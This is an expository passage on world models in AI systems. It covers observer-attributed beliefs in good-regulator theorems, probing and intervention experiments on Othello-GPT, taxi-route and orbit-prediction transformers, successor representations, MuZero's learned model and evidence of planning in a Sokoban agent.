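The general proof translates each part of the definition of a good regulator into a statement about beliefs. The system never leaves R if and only if the beliefs update consistently. R is non-empty if and only if some environment state satisfies the belief of at least one agent state. R lies inside G if and only if the goal is met in every situation that the agent "believes" possible. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if the observer can interpret it as succeeding according to its own beliefs.

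### How much the observer supplies

The beliefs depend on which regulating set the observer chooses, and nothing in the thermostat makes either choice the right one. Once the thermostat has settled, it cycles through only eight combinations, "on" at 20 to 23 °C and "off" at 21 to 24 °C, which also form a regulating set. With this smaller set, a thermostat that is on "believes" that the next reading can't be cold, whereas with the larger set it allows for a cold one.

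The observer also supplies the model of how the room behaves. If a stronger heater warmed the room by 2 °C per step, the same thermostat would still be a good regulator, and the observer could interpret it as believing that heating adds 2 °C. The observer can use both interpretations whichever heater is installed, because Virgo and colleagues don't require the theorem's environment to be the real one.

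Some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always the whole regulating set, however complicated the door's movements are. Virgo and colleagues expect a detective's beliefs, by contrast, to change to reflect what the detective has found out. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Over its eight-step cycle, learning whether the thermostat is on reduces the uncertainty about the temperature from 2.25 bits to 2.

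Like Dennett, Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system's dynamics, so they don't conclude that interpretation is arbitrary. But the observer still has to decide where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. They suggest that studying every possible choice, or scoring some choices as better than others, might remove the need for an observer.

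Baltieri and colleagues connect this approach to the internal model principle. Their models are maps between systems. These maps belong to the designer's description and need not be mechanisms in either system. An observer can read such a map backwards to attribute beliefs to a system. In the town where a pump matches the demand for water, the pump's "medium" setting corresponds to medium demand with the flag either up or down. An observer can therefore interpret the pump as believing that the town is in one of these states. When the shift ends, the belief changes to high demand, again with the flag either up or down.

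This is a simple case of *Bayesian filtering*, which tracks a changing hidden state from observations, but with sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of this kind, for systems without inputs, gives rise to such an interpretation, though one in which observations never affect the beliefs and no two beliefs overlap. The thermostat responds to readings, and 22 °C is possible in both its states, so Bayesian interpretation is the broader notion of a model.

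### What survives of the theorems

The results about recovering a model from a policy still hold in full if a world model is only an observer's description. For example, the estimate of how often the sticky door opens uses only the agent's choices, its competence and the arithmetic of the bets. Someone who denies that the agent represents anything must still accept the estimate, and could use it to bet profitably on the door. The repaired regulator theorem also holds, because which observations lead to the same memory state is a fact about the regulator.

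The theorem of Virgo and colleagues also still holds, but it is much less useful for learning about the environment. They start with a model of the room and show that an observer can attribute it to the thermostat. Nobody could learn from the thermostat alone whether the heater adds one degree or two. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, start with a policy and obtain a model that the observer didn't have. An alignment argument that uses "every good regulator has a model" in the attributed sense relies on a premise that is true even of objects as simple as a doorstop.

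Recovering a world model from an agent's policy doesn't show how the agent is organised internally. In the ring of five rooms, the table agent and the searching agent have the same policy, so recovering the correct map from that policy can't be evidence that an agent searches.

Dennett uses a second set of dot pictures to show that such orderly behaviour need not come from an orderly mechanism. He attributes the opposite view, in the case of beliefs, to Jerry Fodor. Dennett made the first set by printing perfect bars and adding noise. For the second, he started with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly changed the dots in a small window to the majority colour, which sharpened the edges. The results also look like bars, although they didn't start as perfect bars. Close inspection can reveal the difference, so Dennett doesn't say that Fodor must be wrong, only that his view goes well beyond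 the evidence.

The argument from selection theorems therefore needs another premise about which mechanisms training tends to produce. Without it, the argument supports only the conclusion that an observer will be able to recover a model from a trained system's policy.

### Why interventions work

Realists have a good reply when someone can open up the system and change it. When a door in the ring closes, deleting one item from the searching agent's list corrects its routes. The view that the model is only in the observer's description doesn't explain why this one deletion corrects every affected trip.

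Dennett accepts this style of explanation. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a current nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart accurately represents the coast. He also treats manipulation as a test of whether a pattern has causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to its readers affects the crowd more reliably than changing its colour.

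Egan can explain the edit to the list without treating content as a cause. The item on the list is a real structure, the search procedure uses it, and under normal conditions it is there because the door is there. A realist will answer that this explanation already relies on the match between the item and the door, and that the item has its role because of that match. Egan and the realist still disagree about whether the match alone determines a single content or whether the observer's purposes are also needed.

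Someone who wants to edit the agent can often ignore that dispute, because both sides would predict the same result. But the dispute matters if someone locks the door between rooms 1 and 2. The item on the list is still correct if it means "there is a door here", but it is now false if it means "the agent can get through here". An editor who relied on the first interpretation would leave the list unchanged, and the agent would keep walking into the locked door.

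## Evidence for structured models inside trained networks

Anyone who wants to correct the world model inside a trained network must first find out whether the network has one. Good predictions are weak evidence that it does, because training usually covers only some of what could happen, and a network can predict that part correctly without having a model of the rest.

### What a predictor can leave out

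*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a predictor can omit, using an environment like this one. A coin lies under a cup. At each step an agent either tosses the coin again or leaves it alone, and a sensor then reports which side is up, correctly 80% of the time.

After a toss and one report of heads, the odds that the coin shows heads are 4 to 1. If the agent leaves the coin alone, each further report of heads multiplies the odds by 4, and each report of tails divides them by 4. Ten reports of heads in a row give odds of about a million to one. Because the agent could leave the coin alone for any length of time, the odds can take infinitely many values, and each value implies a different chance that the next report is heads. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions must therefore distinguish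 infinitely many states.

Now suppose the agent repeats a fixed routine. It tosses the coin, leaves it alone for one step, and leaves it alone for a second step only if the sensor reports heads after the first. Only five situations can arise under this routine.

| The agent is about to | Chance that the coin shows heads | Chance that the next report is heads |
|---|---|---|
| toss the coin | irrelevant | 50% |
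| leave it for the first time | 80% | 68% |
| leave it for the first time | 20% | 32% |
| leave it for the second time | 94% | 76% |
| leave it for the second time | 50% | 50% |

A model with these five states predicts the agent's actions and the sensor's reports as well as any model could. Baltieri and colleagues add a sixth state to turn it into a model of the environment alone, restricted to this routine. The model enters this state whenever someone asks about an action the agent would not take at that point, such as leaving the coin for a third time, and from then on returns only an error symbol.

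In this example, a network might still learn all of the infinitely many states, because they follow from one short rule about multiplying and dividing odds, and that rule might be easier to learn than five separate cases. But training on records of the agent's routine, however long, would not penalise a network that learned only the five.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming competence at goals that together test every action in every state. A network that learns to predict records of somebody else's behaviour may lack that competence. This is why *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as how observations vary together. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that, before asking what a network's internal state represents, researchers should ask whether it is a state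 of the environment, of the agent, or of the two running together.

### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers usually look for a world model inside a network by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen variable from the network's internal activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value of the variable and picks the value with the highest sum. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

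That supports the information claim but not the structure claim, because the network may never use what the probe reads. Researchers test the structure claim with interventions. They change the activations to represent a different state of the world, much as someone could overwrite the room number in an agent's memory cell, then check whether the output fits that state.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Each new disc must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network used in most language models) to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with no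 information about the board or the rules.

In new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a version without games that begin with one particular move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That version's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The untrained network is an important control because a powerful enough probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves. On that network, the probes with a hidden layer were still wrong more than 25% of the time.

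In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe computes weighted sums, and no weighted sum of the two numbers can reproduce their product. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate, while one for colours never exceeded 75%.

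A probe can therefore mislead researchers by finding information that the network never uses or by missing information that the network stores under other categories. Nanda and colleagues add that the right categories may depend on the observer. If a network that computes gravity has a neuron for the square of a distance, one can describe that neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of the quantity used in Newton's law.

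The interventions provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe gave a different colour for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted both the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal ones it missed.

| Edit | Errors per position without the edit | Errors per position with the edit |
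|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: the same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row matters most because no sequence of legal moves leads to these boards, so the network can't have learned what to predict on them from examples. Nanda and colleagues also used a much simpler edit, adding a fixed direction to the activations for each change, so the editing procedure itself is unlikely to explain the results.

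Othello-GPT therefore satisfies the structure claim for the present state of the board, at least approximately. The edit is more complicated than overwriting one memory cell, since Li and colleagues got their best results by altering five layers in succession. If they had altered only one, later layers would still have drawn on unaltered information about the board. The edits change only the network's representation of where the discs are, not whatever it has learned about how discs change colour, so they are not evidence of a structured model of the dynamics. Because the network predicts legal moves, whether or not they are good, its success is not evidence that it plans.

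*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and matched their internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. This reduces the worry that the board structure comes from a supervised probe rather than from the model. The evidence still comes from decoding, so it doesn't replace the interventions.

### Several routes to the same prediction

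Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the 30th move, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the correct board, and that this happened more often as the game went on. This would not happen if the model always worked out the board first and then derived the legal moves from it. They found the same pattern when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make each legal move legal.

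The likely reason is that legal moves become easier to guess late in the game. Few squares are empty, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a local rule about an empty square and its neighbours may be enough. Yet edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits, or that simple rules produce a first guess that later layers refine using the board.

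Some researchers go further and suspect that many networks have only the local rules, with no single model behind them. The evidence comes mostly from testing networks in situations slightly different from their training.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking whether a network's next moves are legal is a poor way to test its world model. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

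Their own tests use sequences of moves. After the door between rooms 1 and 2 has closed, the five rooms form a corridor in the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. Rooms 3 and 4 both have doors on either side, so they allow the same next moves, but two moves to the left are possible from room 4 and not from room 3. The *distinction* test checks whether a network treats such sequences differently after routes that lead to different places. The *compression* test checks whether it accepts the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. A network that accepted every move everywhere would pass the compression test perfectly and fail the distinction test completely.

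Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some of the training routes were the shortest possible, some were nearly the shortest, to allow for traffic, and some were random walks. The networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. They could usually find the shortest route between two points, and probes seemed to find the vehicle's current position in the networks' activations.

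The sequence tests, however, showed that the networks were far from having the true street map. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' predictions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route-finding also broke down when the researchers added detours.

The probe and sequence-test results are compatible, because a network can accurately represent where it is (state information) without consistently representing which streets lead where (dynamics information). The failures are also consistent with the selection theorems. An agent that could reach every destination from every situation would have to handle detours, and these networks couldn't.

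The reconstructed map may make the networks look worse than they are, because it combines errors from many routes. A network that goes wrong only in a few unusual contexts could still produce a map with many false streets. The detours test the networks' routes directly, so they don't have this problem.

### Orbits and forces

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use a model when they learn something new. The researchers chose this test partly because a probe may find several versions of the world's state in a network's activations but can't show which of them the network uses.

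For the ring of rooms, their test would go as follows. Give each room a label, 0 or 1, at random. Show the network a few routes with the labels of the rooms where they end, and let it guess the labels for other routes. Then repeat this with many different sets of labels. A network that has learned about rooms should give the same label to any two routes that end in the same room. If two routes end in different rooms, it should give them different labels about half the time, as the random labelling does. The two scores are

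R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A network that gives every route the same label has a perfect R but a D of zero, so both scores are necessary.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have extended these examples correctly. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation and changed with the set of solar systems. The researchers conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one compact model.

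This is less surprising given that Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry without Newton's account of force. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit could be predicted separately. A planet's mass has hardly any effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Training on orbits therefore gave the network little reason to represent the planet's mass, which it would need to calculate the force. Like the five-state model of the coin, the network could predict everything it was trained on and still be unable to answer a new question.

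The test could miss a network's model if a little further training doesn't draw on it. This may explain an apparent conflict between two findings about Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that networks generalise according to which moves are legal, and tend to treat different boards alike if they allow the same moves. The interventions on Othello-GPT show that a network's internal board can control its next prediction, but they don't show that the network will use the board for a new task. The difference matters in practice, because the networks that did better on this test also did better when the researchers trained them for tasks that depend on the underlying state.

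### The geometry of beliefs

In another line of research, researchers first calculate what a network's representation should look like. Suppose a process with three hidden states produces a sequence of symbols. An ideal observer who knows the process can work out the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. These three probabilities make up the observer's *belief state*, and since they add up to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle. (For the coin under the cup, which has two hidden states, it would be a point on a line.) For some processes, the points the observer can reach form a fractal.

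Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol in such sequences. They found a linear projection of the final activations that closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match was associated with better predictions. This is better evidence than an accurate probe for a single variable, because a linear projection can rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points but can't do much computing of its own, and because the researchers had a detailed pattern to look for before they began.

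It also shows that a network trained to predict only the next symbol can learn information about later symbols, since a belief state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the rest of the sequence. The result supports a strong version of the information claim but leaves the structure claim open, because a matching shape doesn't show what would happen if someone moved a point from one part of the fractal to another. The networks also took no actions, so training didn't require them to learn how actions would change the process.

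Baltieri and colleagues cite several successors to this work, the latest of which is *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). A factored representation would keep separate facts in separate parts. The theorems about memory did not guarantee this property, so evidence that training produces it would directly support the structure claim. Baltieri and colleagues also suggest looking for any beliefs a network has about its own future actions.

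### Does an intervention test assume its conclusion?

Richens and colleagues object that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. An agent passes such a test if its behaviour after the intervention suits the altered world. In their view, this amounts to assuming that the agent's regret stays low when the world changes, and Richens and Everitt had already shown that such an agent must have learned a causal model.

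But the test isn't circular, even though passing it implies the conclusion, because experimenters don't have to assume that a network will pass. After the edits, Othello-GPT could have kept predicting moves for the original board, which would have left about 2.7 errors per position.

The charge is more serious if researchers choose an edit because it produces the right behaviour. The six corrections to the table of first moves were chosen this way, so we learn very little about the agent from them. In the Othello experiments, the researchers derived the edits from probes trained to read boards, then checked the network's moves, which they had not used to train the probes. They did choose which layers to edit by what worked best, but this gave them much less freedom than choosing a separate edit for each board.

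A network can also pass an intervention test without having a causal model. In the earlier clinic example, a patient with a fever has a 79% chance of infection and one without a fever has a 5% chance. Suppose a network has an internal part for fever, and someone switches it off for a patient who has one. The network's estimate falls from 79% to 5%, which is correct for a patient who arrives without a fever. But if a drug had suppressed this patient's fever, the chance of infection would still be 79%. The edit has a predictable effect, yet the network may have no model of what the drug would do. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about changes like the drug, so an orderly response to an internal edit isn't enough for the theorem to apply.

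Anyone who claims that a network contains a structured model should therefore specify which change in the world the edit is meant to match. Changing one disc to produce a board that no legal game can reach is more like giving a patient the drug than like switching to a new patient, because the rest of the board stays the same. However, the Othello tests change only one square at a time and check only which moves are legal next.

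Richens and colleagues propose recovering a model from the agent's choices instead. As they acknowledge, this method may miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, and a probe might succeed in that case.

### Degrees of structure

These experiments used fairly small networks, each trained on one kind of data, so they are better evidence of what training can produce than of what the largest current systems contain. They also show that having a structured model is a matter of degree.

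One difference is coverage, the range of situations in which the model controls what the network does. The five-state model of the coin is perfect while the agent keeps to its routine and useless otherwise. Measuring coverage requires a list of situations, and if the list includes only those that were common in training, a set of local rules may do as well as a full model.

The parts of a model may also be more or less consistent with one another. Suppose an agent in the ring keeps two lists of doors, one for trips from odd-numbered rooms and one for trips from even-numbered rooms. While both lists are right, it behaves exactly like an agent with a single list. If the door between rooms 1 and 2 closes and someone corrects only the first list, the agent will take the long way from 1 to 2 but walk into the closed door when going from 2 to 1. The taxi networks were similarly inconsistent because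 they allowed different continuations after different routes to the same intersection.

The last difference is what happens after an edit. A good edit corrects everything that depends on the altered fact and leaves everything else alone, without the editor needing to know the answers in advance. Deleting a door from a single list meets this standard, unlike correcting the table of first moves. Changing a disc in Othello-GPT comes close for next-move predictions, although it requires editing several layers.

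How much structure is enough depends on the purpose. Someone editing one fact for use in familiar situations can accept gaps elsewhere in the model. To predict what a system would do in a situation that has never arisen, the system's model needs to cover that situation, and evidence from familiar cases can't show that it does.

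## Model-free and model-based learning as a test of planning

None of the experiments on Othello, taxi routes or orbits showed that a network plans. Reinforcement learning has a standard distinction that seems directly relevant. A *model-based* learner acquires a model of its environment and uses it to decide what to do, while a *model-free* learner finds out which actions lead to reward without acquiring a model. But these labels don't reliably show whether a system plans, because they describe how someone built it, and training can produce things that the builder didn't put there.

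### Two ways to learn values

The *value* of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from that state on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose an agent moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3, where it receives a reward of 10 and stops. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, state 3 has a value of 10, state 2 has a value of 9 and state 1 has a value of 8.1.

The usual model-free method, temporal-difference learning, stores one number for each state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give its rule. After moving from s to s′, the learner computes a prediction error

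δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds αδ to V(s), where R is the reward, γ is the discount (here 0.9) and α is the learning rate. If all the values start at zero and α is 0.5, the first trip along the chain raises only V(3), to 5. The second trip raises V(2) to 2.25, and V(1) doesn't start to rise until the third. After many trips the values settle at 8.1, 9 and 10, but the learner has never recorded that state 2 follows state 1.

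A model-based learner estimates the transition function and the rewards instead, and calculates values from them when it has to choose:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The V on the right is the same calculation one step later, so the learner has to work through the possible futures at every decision, which takes time. In return, a new fact about the environment immediately changes every value that depends on it.

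A learner that keeps its values in a table can't store a model of its environment there, because the table holds only a number for each state. In a neural network, the temporal-difference rule specifies how the output should change, but the layers in between can learn anything that improves the output, possibly including a model and a way of searching it. Calling such a network model-free means that its designer gave it no model or planner, though it may have developed them in training.

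### Changing a reward or a transition

Psychologists have long tested animals for planning by changing something in their situation and watching whether their behaviour adjusts. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a classic test in which an animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of pellet. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and offers the levers again without any pellets. An animal that now avoids the lever for that flavour must have connected the lever with its outcome. Animals usually pass this test early in training, but after long practice they may keep pressing both levers.

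Another test changes a transition instead of a reward. In his detour experiments, the psychologist Edward Tolman blocked a passage in a maze to see whether a rat that had met the barrier would take another route from the start. The two tests are not equally demanding.

The *successor representation* shows why. It stores, for each state s, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state s′ later on, with later visits discounted. If M(s, s′) is this number, then

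V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

From state 1 of the chain, the entries for states 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

Suppose the agent can either enter the chain at state 1 or take a guaranteed reward of 5, and it enters the chain. Someone then places it in state 3 a few times, where it finds that the reward has fallen to 2. It updates one stored number, the reward for state 3, which immediately lowers the value of state 1 to 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so it takes the guaranteed 5. Suppose instead that someone places it in state 2, where it finds that state 2 now leads to state 4, which has no reward. It corrects its predictions for state 2, but its predictions for state 1 still include 0.81 visits to state 3, so it enters the chain again.

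| Learner | Value of state 1 at first | After the reward falls to 2 | After state 2 leads to an empty state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Successor representation | 8.1 | 1.62 | 8.1 |
| Model-based | 8.1 | 1.62 | 0 |

Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. An agent with a successor representation went straight to a newly placed reward but walked towards a new barrier, and it failed the detour test whatever its settings.

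Even a changed reward can mislead this agent, because its predictions assume that it will keep behaving as before. If state 2 had always had a second exit, to a state the agent never visited, and a reward of 20 appeared there, the agent would still estimate the value of state 1 at 8.1, although the value could be 16.2 if it took that exit. The simulated agents avoided this problem because they had learned their predictions while wandering at random.

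An observer can recover every one-step transition under the agent's usual policy from the successor representation, because M = (I − γT)⁻¹, where T is the matrix of those transitions and I is the identity matrix. But one changed transition affects the stored predictions for every state from which the agent might reach it, so the agent can't update M by correcting a single entry. The table of first moves in the ring of five rooms had the same problem. To fix it, Russek and colleagues propose that the agent either store T and calculate M when it has to decide, or update M between decisions by replaying past experience.

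People seem to share some of this inflexibility. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, and are asked which starting stimulus they prefer. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues found that people have difficulty when the transitions change. Most of the standard evidence for model-based behaviour comes from experiments that change the rewards, so some of it may reflect stored predictions.

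### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduces a task that tests for planning on every trial. A participant first chooses between two symbols. Symbol A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the other 30%, and symbol B does the reverse. In each state, the participant then chooses between two options, whose chances of paying out money drift slowly.

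The informative trials are those on which A leads to b and the participant then wins. A simple model-free learner credits the win to A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner instead raises its estimate of b's value. If that estimate rises by 0.2, the value of B rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and that of A by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A reward that follows a rare transition therefore makes a planner more likely to switch to the other choice.

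The 17 participants used both model-free and model-based learning. They tended to repeat first choices that had led to a reward, but this tendency depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In a model that mixes the two kinds of learning, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues simulated this task and found little reason to plan in it. With the best settings, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning does not improve accuracy.

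An experimenter who wants animals to make the effort to plan needs a task in which planning earns more reward. Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a simpler version of the task, in which common transitions happen 80% of the time and each second state offers only one option. One second state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner was rewarded 64.9% of the time and the simple learner 59.4%.

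But the change also made habits more useful. One simulated agent used the last outcome as a cue, choosing A after a win in a or a loss in b and B otherwise. While a is the better state, this rule picks A 80% of the time, whichever state the agent was last in. Choosing A wins 68% of the time and choosing B 32%, so the agent wins about 61% of the time, slightly more than the simple learner. After a rare transition, the agent also switches its choice if it won and repeats it if it lost. That pattern was supposed to identify a planner, but this agent only follows a fixed rule.

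This rule uses only the latest trial, so an analysis of earlier trials distinguishes it from planning. Another of Akam and colleagues' agents is much harder to tell apart from a planner. It keeps estimating which state is currently better, multiplying the odds on a by 4 after each win there and dividing them by 4 after each loss, while allowing for swaps. It then chooses A if a is probably better and B if b is. Its winning rate was not significantly different from the planner's, and its choices looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by fitting models to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but they expect this to be harder with real data.

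Akam and colleagues call the running estimate a form of world model. It is a model of the present state, like the memory cell of the second agent in the ring, and the agent never predicts where A or B will lead. Swapping the destinations, so that A usually leads to b, can therefore distinguish this agent from a planner. An agent that still chose A whenever a was better would win only 32% of the time, while a planner that noticed the swap could return to 68%. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task with such reversals for this reason. The reversals still don't rule out a more complicated habit, because an agent could learn a fixed response to each combination of better state and current destinations.

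These imitations probably do not explain Daw and colleagues' results, since people in such studies usually learn the task's structure in advance and complete only about 200 trials. Akam and colleagues worry more about animals with extensive training. Their worry applies even more to AI systems, which often practise for millions of steps and so have ample opportunity to learn to recognise situations and respond to each without planning.

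### MuZero's model

A system that plans may still have a poor model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which satisfies the planning claim by design. One part of its network encodes the present situation as an internal state. Another predicts the next internal state and the reward from an internal state and a candidate action. A third estimates how good an internal state is and produces a *policy prior*, which indicates which actions look promising there. Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search, repeatedly extending imagined sequences of actions. The search favours sequences with high estimated value, and actions that it has seldom tried or that rank highly in the policy prior.

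Training compares MuZero's predicted rewards, values and policies with the rewards it received and the results of its searches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the predicted internal states are not checked against the world. The model needs only *value equivalence*, meaning it gives the right values for a chosen set of policies, even if it gets other things wrong. Fewer models qualify as the set of policies and value functions they must get right grows, and in the limit only the true model does.

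Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, one to a red room and one to a blue room, and each room contains a chest worth 10. A value-equivalent model can represent both rooms as a single internal state worth 10. This doesn't harm the agent's choices until someone empties the blue chest. The model then can't lower the value of the blue room alone, so further training would have to split the state in two. An agent with a successor representation over the real rooms could record the change immediately, even though it doesn't plan.

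*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence in practice. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the video game Breakout. The agents' models predicted rewards almost exactly over short horizons, but the errors grew with every extra step, even for the agents' own behaviour. The errors also grew as the sequence of actions became one the agents were less likely to take.

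The researchers then removed the policy prior so that the search could explore freely. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the learned values at the ends of the search with simulated play. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model. With the policy prior restored, enough searching improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

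He et al. conclude that the prior saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. They suspect that the model mainly gives MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies. This may understate the value of planning in the complete system, which also uses its learned values and did substantially better with search than without it throughout training. Still, MuZero's model is weakest at predicting the results of unfamiliar actions.

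### A model-free agent that forms plans

The best evidence for planning in a network without a built-in planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that computes for several internal steps before each move. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning and argued from its behaviour that it plans. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), its solve rate rises by 4.7% when it receives the first observation ten times, which gives it more time to compute.

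That result is suggestive, but a network might need more time for something other than comparing plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a representation inside such a network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. The paper also reports that the network sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training rewards this habit.

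Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) make the most complete case in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their definition doesn't require an explicit world model, because the agent can predict consequences by any method.

To look for plans, the researchers trained probes on the network's activations at each square of the board. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if it ever did either. They were far more accurate than similar probes that read the board directly, and the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation,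 the decoded routes matched its later actions more closely.

The researchers then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent had to walk along a route, and in others it had to push a box along one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

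| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls for walking varied widely from one set of random directions to another, perhaps because many kinds of disturbance can divert the agent from a short route. The box pushes at layer 3 are the most convincing result, because random edits hardly ever worked there. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent supplied the rest. In the examples shown, the decoded plan soon followed the new route too.

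The agent's plans also developed at the same time as its benefit from thinking. Among versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million training steps, those with more readable plans solved more extra levels when given time to wait.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. In some examples it begins with an obvious route, drops it when it proves infeasible, and finds a longer one. It also seems to search forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and to revise its plans when walls appear or disappear. But these are selected cases rather than measured effects. The probe labels also came from the agent's later actions, so they don't systematically record the plans it rejected. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in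 a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

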